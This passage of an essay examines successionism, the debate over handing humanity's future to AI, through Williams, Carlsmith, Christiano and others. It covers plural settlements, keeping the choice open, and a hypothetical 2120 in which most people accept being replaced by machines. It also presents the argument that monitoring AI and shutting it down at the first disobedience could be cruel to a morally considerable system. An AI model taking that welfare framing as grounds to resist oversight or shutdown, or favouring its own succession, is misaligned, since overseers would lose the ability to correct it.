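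He also points out that one common reason for fearing AI applies to people too. If a small difference in values would ruin the future once someone had enough power, then other people's values are also a threat, because nobody shares yours exactly. "Continuity with human values" is therefore a vague condition. A successor could continue the values of a Buddhist monk, a Texan oil executive or a committee at an AI company, and each might be disappointed by a future based on the others' values.

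### Protecting a place without proving it best

A 2026 essay against successionism rejects the idea that people must win this argument to survive. It imagines a man who stops you in a forest and offers to replace it with plastic plants and drones. When you list what you like about the forest, such as the smell or the rustling leaves, he promises more of each. The essay argues that you don't have to give up the forest just because you can't define everything you value about it. Likewise, it argues, people may protect their part of the universe and have goals without justifying them, even if somebody claims to have proved that something else would be better.

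A reader objected that the founders of AI companies have goals too, and asked why, if nobody has to justify their goals, the founders should stop building AI or an AI should stop short of taking everything. The reader added that a rule against aggression wouldn't be enough, because people could gradually lose their influence without anyone violating their property rights. The same reader described a future in which someone might find her AI companion wiser and more compassionate than any child she could have, and choose it as her heir. Another reader felt no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of machines, and so denied that those humans were "us".

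The first objection is easier to answer than the others. If everyone may protect what they have, the rule also limits what everyone may take. An AI company that gambles with other people's lives breaks the rule, however sincere its founders are. But the rule couldn't prevent a handover that came about through millions of voluntary sales and wills. To prevent that, people would have to decide together, and they would need to agree on who was entitled to make the decision.

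### Who may decide

One option is to follow the values people hold now. Most people alive today would probably choose a human future, and if they could bind their descendants to that choice, later changes in values could not undo it. But such a rule treats every change in values as a loss. If the British had permanently fixed their values in 1750, Britain might still be trading in slaves. Many people today also think their children should make up their own minds, so a permanent rule would violate some of the values it was meant to preserve.

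A second option is to follow the values people would have if they knew more, had plenty of time to think and listened to those who disagreed. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed building an AI that would work out and follow roughly these values for humanity as a whole. On this approach, a change is progress if careful reflection would lead to it. But someone has to decide what counts as careful reflection. Carlsmith doubts that everyone would reach the same conclusions, since people start from different values and may respond differently to the same arguments. If an AI did the reflecting for us, small choices by its designers could determine the result.

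A plural settlement would divide the future so that no single set of values had to govern all of it. Some places might remain human while others went to AI systems or to mixed communities. Williams suggests a similar arrangement for aliens too different from us to live with, based on a non-aggression pact and coexistence at a distance. Each community's values could drift, as long as it left the others alone.

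The settlement would also have to include AI systems' interests if they have any. Williams thinks our only moral question about animals is how we should treat them, because they can't argue back. Someone who thought the same about intelligent aliens, he says, would have seriously underestimated the problem. Like the aliens, AI systems with interests could argue back. However, Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if AI systems merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and creating ones that threaten humanity. For example, a company might watch a system constantly and shut it down at the first sign of disobedience, which would be a sensible way to handle a dangerous machine but a cruel way to treat a person. The system's consent wouldn't settle the matter if the company had trained it to say yes.

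Finally, people could keep the choice open. Christiano prefers this even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor, because an aligned AI would give them longer to think before doing anything irreversible. Suppose a human future is worth 100, and a possible successor has an 80% chance of producing a future worth 200 and a 20% chance of one worth nothing. If people hand over control now, the expected value is 160. If they first spend 50 years finding out which future the successor would produce, they can hand over control if it is the good one and keep the human future otherwise. This raises the expected value to 180 (0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100), so waiting is better as long as the delay itself reduces expected value by less than 20.

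These numbers are invented, and the gain disappears if 50 years of study would reveal nothing. Keeping the choice open would also require people to remain powerful enough to refuse a handover, so they would need to make at least that part of today's arrangements hard to change. Apart from that, values could change in any way that people could still reverse. The approach gives people time to find out which changes are progress, but it doesn't identify them itself.

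### Telling progress from loss

Most people now regard the abolition of slavery as progress. But every generation tends to approve of the changes that produced its own opinions, so its approval is weak evidence that those changes were good. It helps to look at how abolition came about. Defenders of slavery relied on false claims about the people they enslaved, so abolition corrected a mistake that its opponents should have recognized by their own standards. Former slaves such as Frederick Douglass also took part in the argument, and their testimony helped change people's minds.

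Williams offers another test, which he mentions in a footnote to "The Human Prejudice" and develops in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). When people accept an arrangement that benefits those who have power over them, we can ask whether they would still accept it if they understood how they came to accept it. Suppose a servant believes that her employers are naturally superior because she was taught this at a school they paid for. If she would drop the belief on learning this, her acceptance does little to justify the arrangement. The test can't show that a belief is true, but it lets us question a change in values without assuming that our own values are right.

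The history of moral progress is also a poor argument for replacing humanity. When societies came to take women, other races and animals more seriously, nobody who already counted had to disappear. If people discovered that some machines could feel, giving those machines moral consideration alongside humans would fit that history.

### A generation that no longer minds

In one hypothetical future, people in 2120 live comfortably on income from AI. They grew up with AI tutors and companions, and few of them have children. In a secret ballot, 90% sincerely say that they don't mind if machines replace humanity. People would stop having children, nobody would be killed, and AI systems that everyone considers wise and kind would carry on.

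Letting humanity die out by choosing not to have children would be wrong by today's values, but nobody could decently enforce a ban on it. People in 2120 would be making decisions about their own lives, and the only sure way to overrule them would be to force them to have children they didn't want. We may hope our descendants will want a human future, and we can try to leave them good reasons to want one, but that doesn't give us authority over their families.

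Reflecting from our own values, we would probably call the change a loss, but the people of 2120 might endorse it after reflecting from theirs. Their reflection seems the better guide if they are free to reach a different conclusion. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which Carlsmith discusses in his essays, C. S. Lewis warned that one generation's power to shape the next is really power that some people gain over others. If the companies that made the tutors and companions stood to profit from the handover, Williams's test would be very important. People would need to learn who had shaped their views and why, and then have time to reconsider them.

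Under a plural settlement, the 90% could decide only for themselves. The other 10% would be entitled to go on having children, and to enough land, energy and medicine to do it. In a world of 8 billion people, they would number 800 million, more than the Earth's population in 1700. Their survival would also keep the choice open, because any grandchildren of the majority could still join them. Since a plural settlement would protect a minority this large, the hard case is one in which practically nobody objects.

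Even then, not minding is different from consenting. Someone who has never had any influence may stop wanting it because wanting it is painful. Drago and Laine fear this will happen to a future underclass. Before treating the vote as consent, people could spend a generation owning the machines and being able to switch them off. If they still didn't mind, and knew how they had come to feel that way, it would be hard to say they were mistaken. Williams might find their lack of loyalty sad, and Singer would ask how the machines' lives compared with those of the people who would no longer be born.

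We could be sorry too if humanity died out, as a woman may be sorry that her language will die with her without thinking that her grandchildren have a duty to speak it. Her grandchildren can still learn the language later if she leaves recordings. But if the last people changed their minds when they were too old to have children, humanity could return only if the machines chose to bring it back.
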